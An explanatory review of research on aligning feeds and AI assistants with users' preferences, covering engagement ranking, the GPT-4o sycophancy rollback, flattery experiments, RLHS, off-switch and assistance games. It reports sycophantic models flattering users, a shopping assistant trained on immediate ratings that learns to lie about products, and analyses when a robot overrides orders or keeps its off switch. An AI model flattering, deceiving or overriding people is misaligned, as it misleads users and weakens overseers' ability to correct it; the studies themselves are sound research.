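*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of single posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each user completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tolerance, tradition and pleasure. The researchers looked at which values appeared in each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the person follows, and in the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects.

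404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from accounts people followed reflected their values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values.

Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* attributes this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with than with posts they find palatable. Epstein told 404 Media, more narrowly, that most people's engagement consisted of likes and reposts, and that the clear conflict with their values was in their replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from the other interactions. If each reply counted ten times as much as any other interaction, for example, replies would account for 42% of the total weight.

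This may not be a case of craving. Someone who argues with a post that offends her may be acting on her values, and may be just as glad the next morning that she replied. She may also want to see fewer posts like it, in which case the algorithm is wrong to use her reply as a reason to show her more.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein does not know whether that is because X carries more right-wing posts or because Democrats argue with them more.

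X has also changed its algorithm since. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, confirmed in August 2026 that X's use of predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding. He said that X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, much of the problem came from one badly chosen weight, and X could fix it and still optimize for engagement.

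### Feeds that users rank by their values

A more direct approach is to let people say which values they want in their feed. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave users of X a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values, running from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The language model GPT-4o rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The feed then put posts in order of

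score = Σ (slider setting × strength of that value in the post)

Suppose a post rates 4 for caring and 3 for wealth. A user who sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5 gives it a score of 4 − 1.5, or 2.5.

The experiments tested whether people could recognise the resulting feeds. In the first, 141 people saw two unlabelled feeds made from their own posts, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people moved the sliders themselves and then tried to pick out the feed they had designed. They succeeded 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more than one.

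The sliders had a visible effect, but the experiments don't show that people preferred the result. Each person used the system in a single session, and nobody had to choose a feed to keep using.

In the second experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let 47 people build feeds with all 19 sliders, then compared the order of the posts with X's order. The average correlation was 0.06, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. The researchers conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. But randomly shuffling the posts would also give about 0, so X's order seems unrelated to these values rather than opposed to them. The comparison also covers only posts that X had selected for the "For You" feed, so it can't show what X left out.

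The slider settings of the same 47 people had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their questionnaire answers, which is a reason for caution about the study by Epstein and colleagues. Someone may value tradition at home without wanting to read about it on her phone. A feed that doesn't match her general values may therefore still suit her, and her answer about a particular post is better evidence of what she wants to see.

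### Does a calmer feed cost enjoyment?

If engagement ranking gave people what they wanted, they should enjoy a site less without it. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a field experiment that tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, William Brady and his team randomly gave 2,000 users one of three feeds:

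- an engagement feed, built to resemble those of X and Meta
- a feed with the newest posts first
- a "diversified" feed, which reduced the influence of extreme users by ranking the most prolific posters lower, and made toxic posts less likely to appear.

Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

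The team assigned the feeds at random, so this is stronger evidence about cause and effect than the studies of X. The participants also used their feeds for weeks and answered questions about the site every week, so their answers are less hypothetical than an opinion of one tweet. But people can enjoy a site they wish they used less. Bluesky's users also lean left, and an election is an unusual time.

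The experiment also points to a cause other than users' own cravings. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. A small group writes most of these posts and responds to them, and an engagement algorithm then spreads them to everyone else. Most participants would therefore have received such posts because of other people's choices, even if they never responded to any themselves.

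### How far can we trust what people say?

People may say they want serious news because it sounds good. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to avoid this problem by asking participants to design a feed for an invented person. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. The participants considered the feeds they designed more satisfying and higher in quality than one that maximised engagement.

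None of them had to use the feed on an evening when they were tired, though. The researchers also wanted to understand the gap between what people say and what they do, so they excluded four people whose behaviour matched what they said. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is.

A feed can also change the opinions that people later use to judge it. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Science Media Centre España's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that the study had nearly 5,000 participants and that switching from the algorithmic feed to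 the chronological one had no comparable effect. If a user says after seven weeks that her feed suits her views, that may be partly because the feed has changed her views.

Such effects don't always appear. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram which found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political parties within three months.

People may also endorse engagement that looks bad to others. A campaigner against a new road may want to read every infuriating post about it. The studies of feeds treat anger as a warning sign, but only she can say whether her anger is unwelcome or is why she opened the app.

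### Flattery and ratings

Chat assistants can learn from ratings, but a user usually rates an answer before she has acted on it, when a pleasant answer and a useful one can look the same. Ratings can therefore be misleading, even though they seem more reliable than clicks because the user is judging the answer.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training rewards a model for answers that do well on several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

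OpenAI's checks before release mostly measured things that flattery does not harm. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted the users over the testers. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

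This shows that a large developer can collect users' approval and still miss a serious fault. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the fault, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its own diagnosis as early. OpenAI also did not report later asking the users who had liked the update whether they still did.

#### Experiments on flattering advice

Controlled experiments can separate flattery from other changes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how common flattery is. It gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models told them they were not in 51% of cases on average.

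They then ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that was either flattering or not. The table compares the answers of people who got flattery with the answers of those who didn't.

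| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the assistant's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings, or on how often people came back, would therefore train the assistant to flatter. One possible reason for the effect is that the flattering assistant mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

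The experiments are good evidence that flattery changes people's judgement and raises the ratings they give. They are weaker evidence of what people would want on reflection. Each participant used only one kind of assistant, so nobody chose flattery knowing what the alternative was like. The researchers asked participants straight after the conversation how willing they were to apologise, but did not measure whether anyone did apologise or was glad of it later.

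The assumption that repairing the relationship is better is also a value judgement. It is reasonable for the imagined disputes, where many readers had agreed on who was at fault. But in the real disputes, the assistant heard only one side, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise.

### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Several of them work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A language model classified each conversation by its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For instance, a conversation might distort a user's actions if she kept asking what to text someone she was dating and sent whatever Claude wrote.

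Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. These are rates of risk, because a single conversation seldom shows what happened next or what the user values.

A separate sample contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than average. When there were also signs that the distortion had actually happened, the share was below average for value judgements and actions, but still above average for beliefs.

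The researchers compared ratings of different conversations and did not follow the same people over time, so the ratings don't show that people liked the advice, acted on it and then changed their minds. The researchers also often identified distorted actions by the user's own regret, as when someone wrote "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted, and they note that this helps explain the low ratings. The high ratings for distorted beliefs have the same weakness, because one sign of a distorted belief was a user telling Claude that it had opened her eyes.

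The finding about beliefs still matters. If an assistant convinces a user that her colleagues are spying on her, she may be grateful, and she will stay grateful as long as she believes it. Her ratings during that time will not reveal the problem.

People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Handing over a decision isn't always a mistake, and someone who dreads writing awkward messages may be happy to leave them to Claude permanently. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer.

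They also tested whether training would reward such answers. Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, a program trained on human judgements to predict which of several answers people would prefer. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, then used a preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets of those answers. Choosing from more answers did not noticeably raise or lower how often the winning answer took over the user's judgement. This preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may be why it didn't make the problem worse, as one trained on raw thumbs-up data might have.

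### Asking for the rating later

If people approve of bad advice because they haven't yet seen its results, a developer could wait until they have before asking for their feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues tried this in *RLHS* (2025) with an assistant that advises shoppers.

In the main task, a simulated shopper chooses among three products or buys nothing. The assistant can see every product's features, but the shopper has to ask. Her true score is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that lacks the feature she needs. If she buys something that has it, her score is the lowest price that would have met her need divided by the price she paid, so paying $800 when $600 would have been enough scores 0.75.

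A made-up case shows why the timing of the rating matters. The shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three has it. If the assistant says so, she buys nothing and scores 0. If it falsely claims that the cheapest one is 8K, and she is 90% sure that this is true, the score she expects is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

If she rates the answers immediately, she will rate the lie above the honest answer. Once the television arrives, the lie is worth −1 to her and the honest answer 0, so if she rates them then, she will rate the honest answer higher.

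Liang and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-2-7B, on ratings from a larger model that played the shopper. When the shopper gave ratings immediately, her satisfaction rose throughout training, but her true score fell below zero, meaning she would have done better to buy nothing. When she gave ratings after learning something about the outcome, both rose, and her true score ended above zero. Immediate ratings had the same harmful effect when the task was recommending restaurants or advising students on courses. In an online study with real people, the assistant trained on the later ratings gave better results and left users more satisfied.

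The training had effects beyond shopping. On a general test of truthfulness, the model trained on later ratings improved, and the one trained on immediate ratings got worse.

A developer can't have people buy a television for every training example, so a language model simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation removes the reason to lie as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant tells the user, even if it is inaccurate. If it overestimates how well television purchases turn out, it does so equally after an honest answer and after a lie.

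That protects the user from a dishonest assistant, but not from one that lacks relevant facts. An assistant that simulated Saturday's dinner without knowing about the friend's allergy would predict that everyone would enjoy the wheat cake. It would have to ask the user on Sunday, after the real dinner, to learn that the rice flour was the right choice.

Waiting helps only if the user can eventually see what went wrong. A shopper will notice that her television isn't 8K, but a user who believes her colleagues are spying on her may give the same rating a month later. The experiment also doesn't address which preferences to serve, because the researchers decided what the shopper needed and how much price mattered. In the crisps example, a rating at midnight would leave out how the user feels the next day. A rating at breakfast would include that, but by then she might have forgotten how much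 they cheered her up after her shift.

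## When should a weaker assistant follow instructions rather than its own estimate?

Suppose a user tells her assistant to buy one of two products, but the assistant estimates that the other would suit her better. She picks the right product 90% of the time, and the assistant would pick it 70% of the time. Assume that their mistakes are independent and that either mistake would cost her the same. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

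user right, assistant wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

assistant right, user wrong: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

They therefore disagree 34% of the time, and the assistant is right in only 0.07 / 0.34, or 21%, of those cases, so it should buy what she asked for. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would be right in 68% of disagreements. If that assistant always deferred to her, it would buy the right product 90% of the time instead of 95%.

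When the stakes are equal, the user or the assistant should decide, whichever is right more often, even if their mistakes are not independent. Independence affects only how often the more accurate one is right when they disagree. For example, an assistant that learned from the user's past choices may repeat all the user's mistakes and add some of its own, in which case it is wrong every time they disagree.

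Unequal stakes can reverse the answer. With the utilities from the flour example, swapping the user's rice flour for wheat gains 2 if everyone can eat the cake and loses 108 if a guest has an allergic reaction. The assistant should override her only if it is more than 108/110, or about 98%, sure that nobody has the allergy, so being right in 68% of disagreements is far from enough.

The assistant also has to use its accuracy on the kind of decision at hand rather than its overall accuracy. It may be right 95% of the time across the weekly shop because it compares prices well, but still be very bad at guessing who is coming to dinner. It probably overrates itself on guesses like that, since it doesn't know which facts it is missing.

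### Learning from a user's orders

An assistant that sees many orders can do better than this calculation suggests, because it can learn from all of them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out how much the assistant gains, and when the gain turns into a loss, in *Should Robots be Obedient?*

In their model, a user gives an order at each step, and a robot (their word for any autonomous system) decides whether to obey. Each action has features, such as price and taste, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the user knows the weights, but she follows the noisy-choice rule, so she sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot estimates the weights from all her orders, including the latest, and takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

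A robot that has the right model of the user and applies Bayes' rule provably never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. Because it can always choose to obey, it departs from the user's order only when it expects to do better. The two robots behave identically only if the user never makes mistakes.

The earlier example of a user choosing between cheap and fast flights shows where the gain comes from. If the assistant starts with no idea which she prefers but knows her λ, it should book whichever kind she has ordered more often. The table shows how often it books the right flight after an odd number of orders.

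| Orders so far, including the latest | User with λ = 2 | User with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 3 | 96% | 68% |
| 11 | above 99% | 80% |
| 101 | above 99% | 99% |

An obedient assistant never improves on the figures in the first row. After three orders, the learning assistant is ahead by 8 percentage points with the reliable user and 6 with the unreliable one. After 101 orders, it is ahead by 12 points with the reliable user and 37 with the unreliable one. The assistant can gain more by learning from a user who makes more mistakes, but it does so more slowly because each of her orders is weaker evidence of what she wants. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features, where λ was 0.5 except when they varied it.

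The theorem doesn't cover cravings, because they cause mistakes that don't follow the noisy-choice rule, as when a user orders crisps on most nights against her better judgement.

Milli and colleagues also studied a simpler robot that has no prior and picks the weights that make the user's orders most likely. It has two advantages for a weaker assistant. It obeys her first order if any set of weights would make that order the best choice. Its actions also stay the same if it has the wrong value of λ, because λ only rescales the weights it picks. A wrong value can change the Bayesian robot's actions, because λ also affects how quickly her orders outweigh its prior.

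### Missing and surplus features

Teaching risk measures how much an assistant's missing features could matter to its user. Milli and colleagues tested how missing features affect obedience in a simulated robot. When the robot lacked some features the user cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When it had irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more than it needed to, but it still did better than the obedient robot and eventually gained as much as it would have with the right features.

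The difference arises because enough orders will push the weight on an irrelevant feature towards zero, but no amount of data can make the robot put weight on a feature it doesn't have. It can only treat orders based on that feature as mistakes. Designers who are unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot begins by obeying every order for a fixed period. It then checks each order separately to see whether any set of weights would have made that order the best choice. If too many orders fail, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to use its own estimate.

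Suppose an assistant knows only the prices of three boxes of eggs, and the user orders the middle-priced one. If she wanted to save money, she would have ordered the cheapest, and if she liked expensive eggs, she would have ordered the most expensive. No weight on price can explain her choice, but she could have chosen that box because the hens were better kept.

With an initial period of ten orders, the robot that ran this test did better than the one that didn't when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test would be harder to apply to real shopping. The simulations had as many features as options, so some set of weights could explain almost any order, even a mistaken one. An assistant with three features and forty yoghurts to choose from couldn't explain many of the user's ordinary mistakes, and might never stop obeying. The test can also come too early to detect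 a missing feature, for example if the first guest with a wheat allergy arrives a year after the first ten orders.

### A reason to accept correction

A designer can build obedience into an assistant, but obedience would be more robust if the assistant's only aim, helping its user, gave it a reason to let her stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for such a reason in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their game, a robot is unsure how much an action is worth to the user. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or press the off switch.

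Suppose the assistant is considering the flour swap and puts the chance of an allergy at 1%. If she stops it, her original order stands, which counts as 0. The two main choices are worth

swap at once: 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 108 = 0.90

wait for her decision: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.98

Waiting is better because she will allow a good swap and stop a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better when the assistant thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. When she presses the switch, the assistant learns that its plan was bad for her, which it would not learn from a power cut.

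This reason for waiting weakens if the user is unreliable or the assistant is more certain. The table extends the example to a user who sometimes answers wrongly, with the same probability whether the swap is good or bad.

| Assistant's estimate of the chance of an allergy | Value of swapping at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
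| 1% | 0.90 | 1.98 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 1.89 | 2.00 | 5% |

For a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the general formula is

incentive to wait = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is how much the user's chance of allowing the action rises when the action becomes slightly more valuable to her. P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she did so at random. If the robot is certain, σ² is 0 and only this loss remains. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that a robot with an error-prone user will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

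Sometimes an assistant should not defer to its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. But a weaker assistant risks being certain when it is wrong. If it has never considered allergies, it will assign them zero probability and see no reason to consult a user who occasionally makes mistakes.

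In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Making the assistant doubt everything is therefore not a solution.

#### When each knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the user knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They prove that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring to a rational user if it has no relevant information she lacks. But even a weaker assistant often knows something she doesn't, such as the price of every yoghurt in the shop.

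In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

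If the assistant always asks for permission, a user with version 2.0 should agree and a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because for her the code is worth −1 on average. This policy gives an average result of 1. The best policy is to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75.

The assistant in this example can only request permission. If it could also tell the user which code it has, she could make every decision without loss. An assistant that defers should therefore pass on what it knows along with its request. Garber and colleagues warn that partial measures, such as giving the user more information or the assistant less, sometimes make the best policy less deferential.

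### Assistance games beyond a single decision

The off-switch game is a small assistance game. In the general form of an assistance game, the user and the assistant both act repeatedly in the same environment and receive the same reward. Because that reward depends on the user's actual goal, the assistant gains nothing from an answer that merely looks good, and it has a reason to find out what she wants before it acts.

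For years, researchers could solve only tiny versions of these games, because the assistant has to plan while keeping track of every goal the user might have. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved a much larger one based on the video game Minecraft. The assistant helps the user build a house from a blueprint that only she can see. They work on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. They gain a point for each correct block that either of them places or removes, and lose a point for each incorrect one.

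A standard training method failed because it had to learn to guess the goal and act on the guess at the same time. Most early guesses were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. One part of a neural network predicts the blueprint, another predicts what the user will do next, and a search program uses both to plan. Training it required a realistic simulated user, which Laidlaw and colleagues based on a planning program and recordings of five people.

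Sixteen people then each built a house five times. The first attempt was for practice. In the other four, they built alone or with one of three helpers, in varying order, and were told nothing about the helper. They rated each helper out of 5.

| Helper | Average rating for helpfulness |
|---|---|
| AI trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human player | 4.0 |

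People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high and the user broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful while it is still unsure of the goal. But the blueprint was exact and fixed, and users could display it in the game, so they never had to work out what they wanted. Mistakes were also easy to undo, since a misplaced block takes one action to remove.

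#### Two results from July 2026

An assistant and its user also have to learn how to work together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where what the user wants can change every round. The assistant sees only what she does, responds, and then sees the reward they both get. The paper compares their total reward with what they would have earned by following the best fixed pair of rules, one for her and one for the assistant.

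It gives learning methods for both that guarantee an average, over many rounds, of at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that best result. It also proves that no fast method can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless computers can use random choices to quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. This limit applies to the worst case, and many real tasks may be easier.

The guarantee also holds only if the user follows a particular learning method and the assistant sees the reward. A shopping assistant, for example, never sees whether the cake was a success. The user's wants can't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, which rules out a user who eats more crisps because the assistant bought more.

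*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a different problem, in which the user can't make the assistant understand her at all. "Corrigible" means that the user can correct the assistant. In the paper's example, a user and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The user places the third block and the robot places the last.

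Suppose she wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She puts her block at the side. An ordinary inference program assumes that someone who wanted the second shape would do this half the time, so its belief in the first shape becomes

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. It would also have completed the second shape if the user had put her own block on top. If the robot initially gives the shape she wants a probability below one third, no move of hers will get that shape built.

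The robot can solve this by treating her move as a message. If she had wanted the second shape, she could have made that clear by putting her block on top, so a block at the side must mean she wants the first. She can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in a single round if every goal has a move that signals it and signalling leaves the user no worse off.

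Real users may not know the code. Someone who wants the second shape but places her block without thinking will put it at the side half the time and get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism of this kind, but answer that the robot is at least more responsive to what the user does, even if its model of her is wrong. They demonstrate the method only on the block example, without real users.

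### Asking and advising

In the flour example, the assistant could ask the user. It should do so if it expects the answer to improve the decision by more than the interruption burdens her. If it would otherwise swap the flour, asking gains an expected 1.08 when the assistant thinks the chance of an allergy is 1%, and 0.11 when it thinks the chance is 0.1%. If an interruption makes her worse off by 0.5, the assistant should ask in the first case but not in the second. Garber and colleagues note that the off-switch results depend on feedback placing no burden on the user.

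This rule has a weakness: the assistant estimates the value of a question from its own model, so if it has never considered allergies, the question seems worthless. Real agents have a similar problem, and even the best one on the iPhone benchmark often failed to ask for details it needed. Surprise may be a better trigger for asking, because the assistant can notice that the order is unusual without being able to explain the rice flour. If it is willing to obey, it doesn't need to ask, because it already knows from her order what to buy.

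The assistant can also advise the user and let her act. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski designed an assistant that makes suggestions of the form "have you considered doing this?" It models her as picking the best action she can think of, then comparing it with the suggestion, and it learns her goals and biases from which suggestions she accepts and rejects. This assistant can be bolder than one that acts for her, since she can turn down a bad idea.

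In tests with simulated users who were planning a day trip or managing stock, an assistant that only gave advice got better results than assistants that first learned the user's goal and then took over. A version that could both advise and act did better still, but gave up some of the safety of leaving the user in control. The objection is that the user has to recognise bad advice. That is a reasonable expectation for a planning problem she understands, but a suggestion can also tempt her, as when an assistant suggests crisps at midnight.

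### Serving narrow and near-term wants

An assistant can also help with what its user is doing now without guessing what she wants from life. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes two extremes. An ambitious learner works out her very long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them after her death, while a narrow learner works out her immediate aims, such as scheduling an appointment.

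In a related post on Arbital, he describes "act-based" agents, which choose each action by what the user would approve of, tell them to do, or prefer them to do. He argues that these agents can tolerate large errors in their model of the user. Even a crude model predicts that she wouldn't approve of being harmed or manipulated. So an agent with a roughly right model will ask her what to do without manipulating her, and she can correct its other mistakes.

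The main drawback is that such an agent has only as much foresight as its user. This matters little when the user plans better than the assistant, but it matters more once the assistant is more capable. Christiano thinks users could keep up for some time, because they can take days to check a decision that an AI made in seconds, and can use other assistants to help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objected that a program might learn the wrong general rule about people, for instance that they approve of whatever maximises utility by the program's own standards. It could then do something irreversible. Christiano replied that such a rule would predict people's approval badly, and that this should be easy to recognise. Ryan Carey commented that the argument works for actions that resemble what people normally do. But a program that searches hard for the highest-scoring action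 may find a strange one that its model wrongly rates as excellent.

Near-term wants also include cravings. One reader's interpretation, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, is that the agent should do what the user would want to happen soon if she had a long time to think about it. It compares this to the chess program AlphaZero, whose initial choice of move may differ from its choice after a long search. This interpretation might exclude the midnight crisps, but only by making the assistant predict the user's reflective preferences, which is much of what the narrow approach was meant to avoid.

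A different objection is that immediate aims are usually means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste but eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

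They prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible result. For example, a user goes without treats for a week to pay for a holiday. The week is worth −1 to her and the holiday 20, and she can do this only about once every hundred weeks. Her assistant sees her choose to save and gives saving a value of +1. It calculates that saving every week earns 1 per week, while a cycle that includes the holiday earns about 0.2. It therefore has her save every week and never books the holiday, so she loses 1 per week.

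This damage requires an assistant that plans far ahead with the wrong values. An assistant that helps for a single week and then returns control to the user does much less damage, because she will book the holiday herself. But designers can't assume the error will be rare. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge short stretches of behaviour partly by where that behaviour leads, a standard way of learning from their comparisons confuses means with ends.

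### Keeping the user's options open

If the assistant can't reach the user before the shop's deadline, it may not have to decide what she wants. Ordering both kinds of flour costs a little more and lets her bake either cake. More generally, an assistant can favour actions that leave her able to do many things later, and avoid those she can't undo. It needs a good model of what actions lead to, but doesn't seem to need a theory of her goals.

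It is hard to decide which options count, because every order uses money and cupboard space that could have gone to something else. An assistant that counted possible outcomes would value a choice between forty nearly identical yoghurts above a choice between two cakes, one of which would make a guest ill. To weigh options properly, it needs some idea of what the user might use them for, so it still faces part of the problem of inferring her goals.

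Some users also want fewer options. The smart pantry's owner chooses small bags of Doritos, and Beth takes a detour to avoid the doughnuts. An assistant that tried to keep every option open would restock the large bags and route Beth past the doughnuts.

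## How do outcomes change as the assistant catches up with the user?

An assistant that replaces rice flour with wheat flour makes a serious mistake, but its user has a good chance of catching it. She can see the wrong bag in the basket, she knows what she ordered, and she has until Saturday to change it. Examples like this support the optimistic view that weaker assistants' mistakes about what people want will be small, visible and easy to correct. If so, designers can get a lot wrong early on and fix it as assistants improve.

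### When mistakes are easy to correct

The argument has some force. A very limited assistant usually can't do much damage before its user notices. If she understands the task better than it does, she can recognise a bad result. An assistant with a crude model of her also can't deliberately hide its mistakes, because that requires predicting what she will check.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when correction is enough. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the robot's goal is a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what she wants) that includes only some of them. At regular intervals, she checks the state of the world and can change the goal or switch the robot off.

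They prove that the user keeps gaining if she always gives the robot the features that matter most to her at that moment, at least until the features left out matter just as much. The proof assumes that the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast she reacts, and leaves her able to change its goal. It also assumes that she can see every feature she cares about.

A shopping assistant nearly meets these conditions, since it places one order a week and the user can read and edit the basket. A video recommender understands people much less well than a modern assistant does, but it meets hardly any of the conditions. It picks what millions of people see next, and each of them sees only their own feed. If a faulty ranking wastes one minute a day for each of 100 million users, they lose about 190 years in total every day, although no one loses enough to complain.

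Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender whose designers care about the sum of four scores: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the scores can't total more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the recommender to maximise only ad revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, using made-up starting scores and assuming no score falls below zero.

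| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total the recommender maximises | Total the designers care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Designers who checked when their total stood at 20 would be pleased, and could keep the gain by changing the goal then. If they left the recommender running, they would end up worse off than when they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eventually happens with any fixed goal that leaves something out, whatever method the system uses to pursue it. The proof requires, roughly, that each feature matters less the more of it there is, and that at least one neglected feature can get bad enough.

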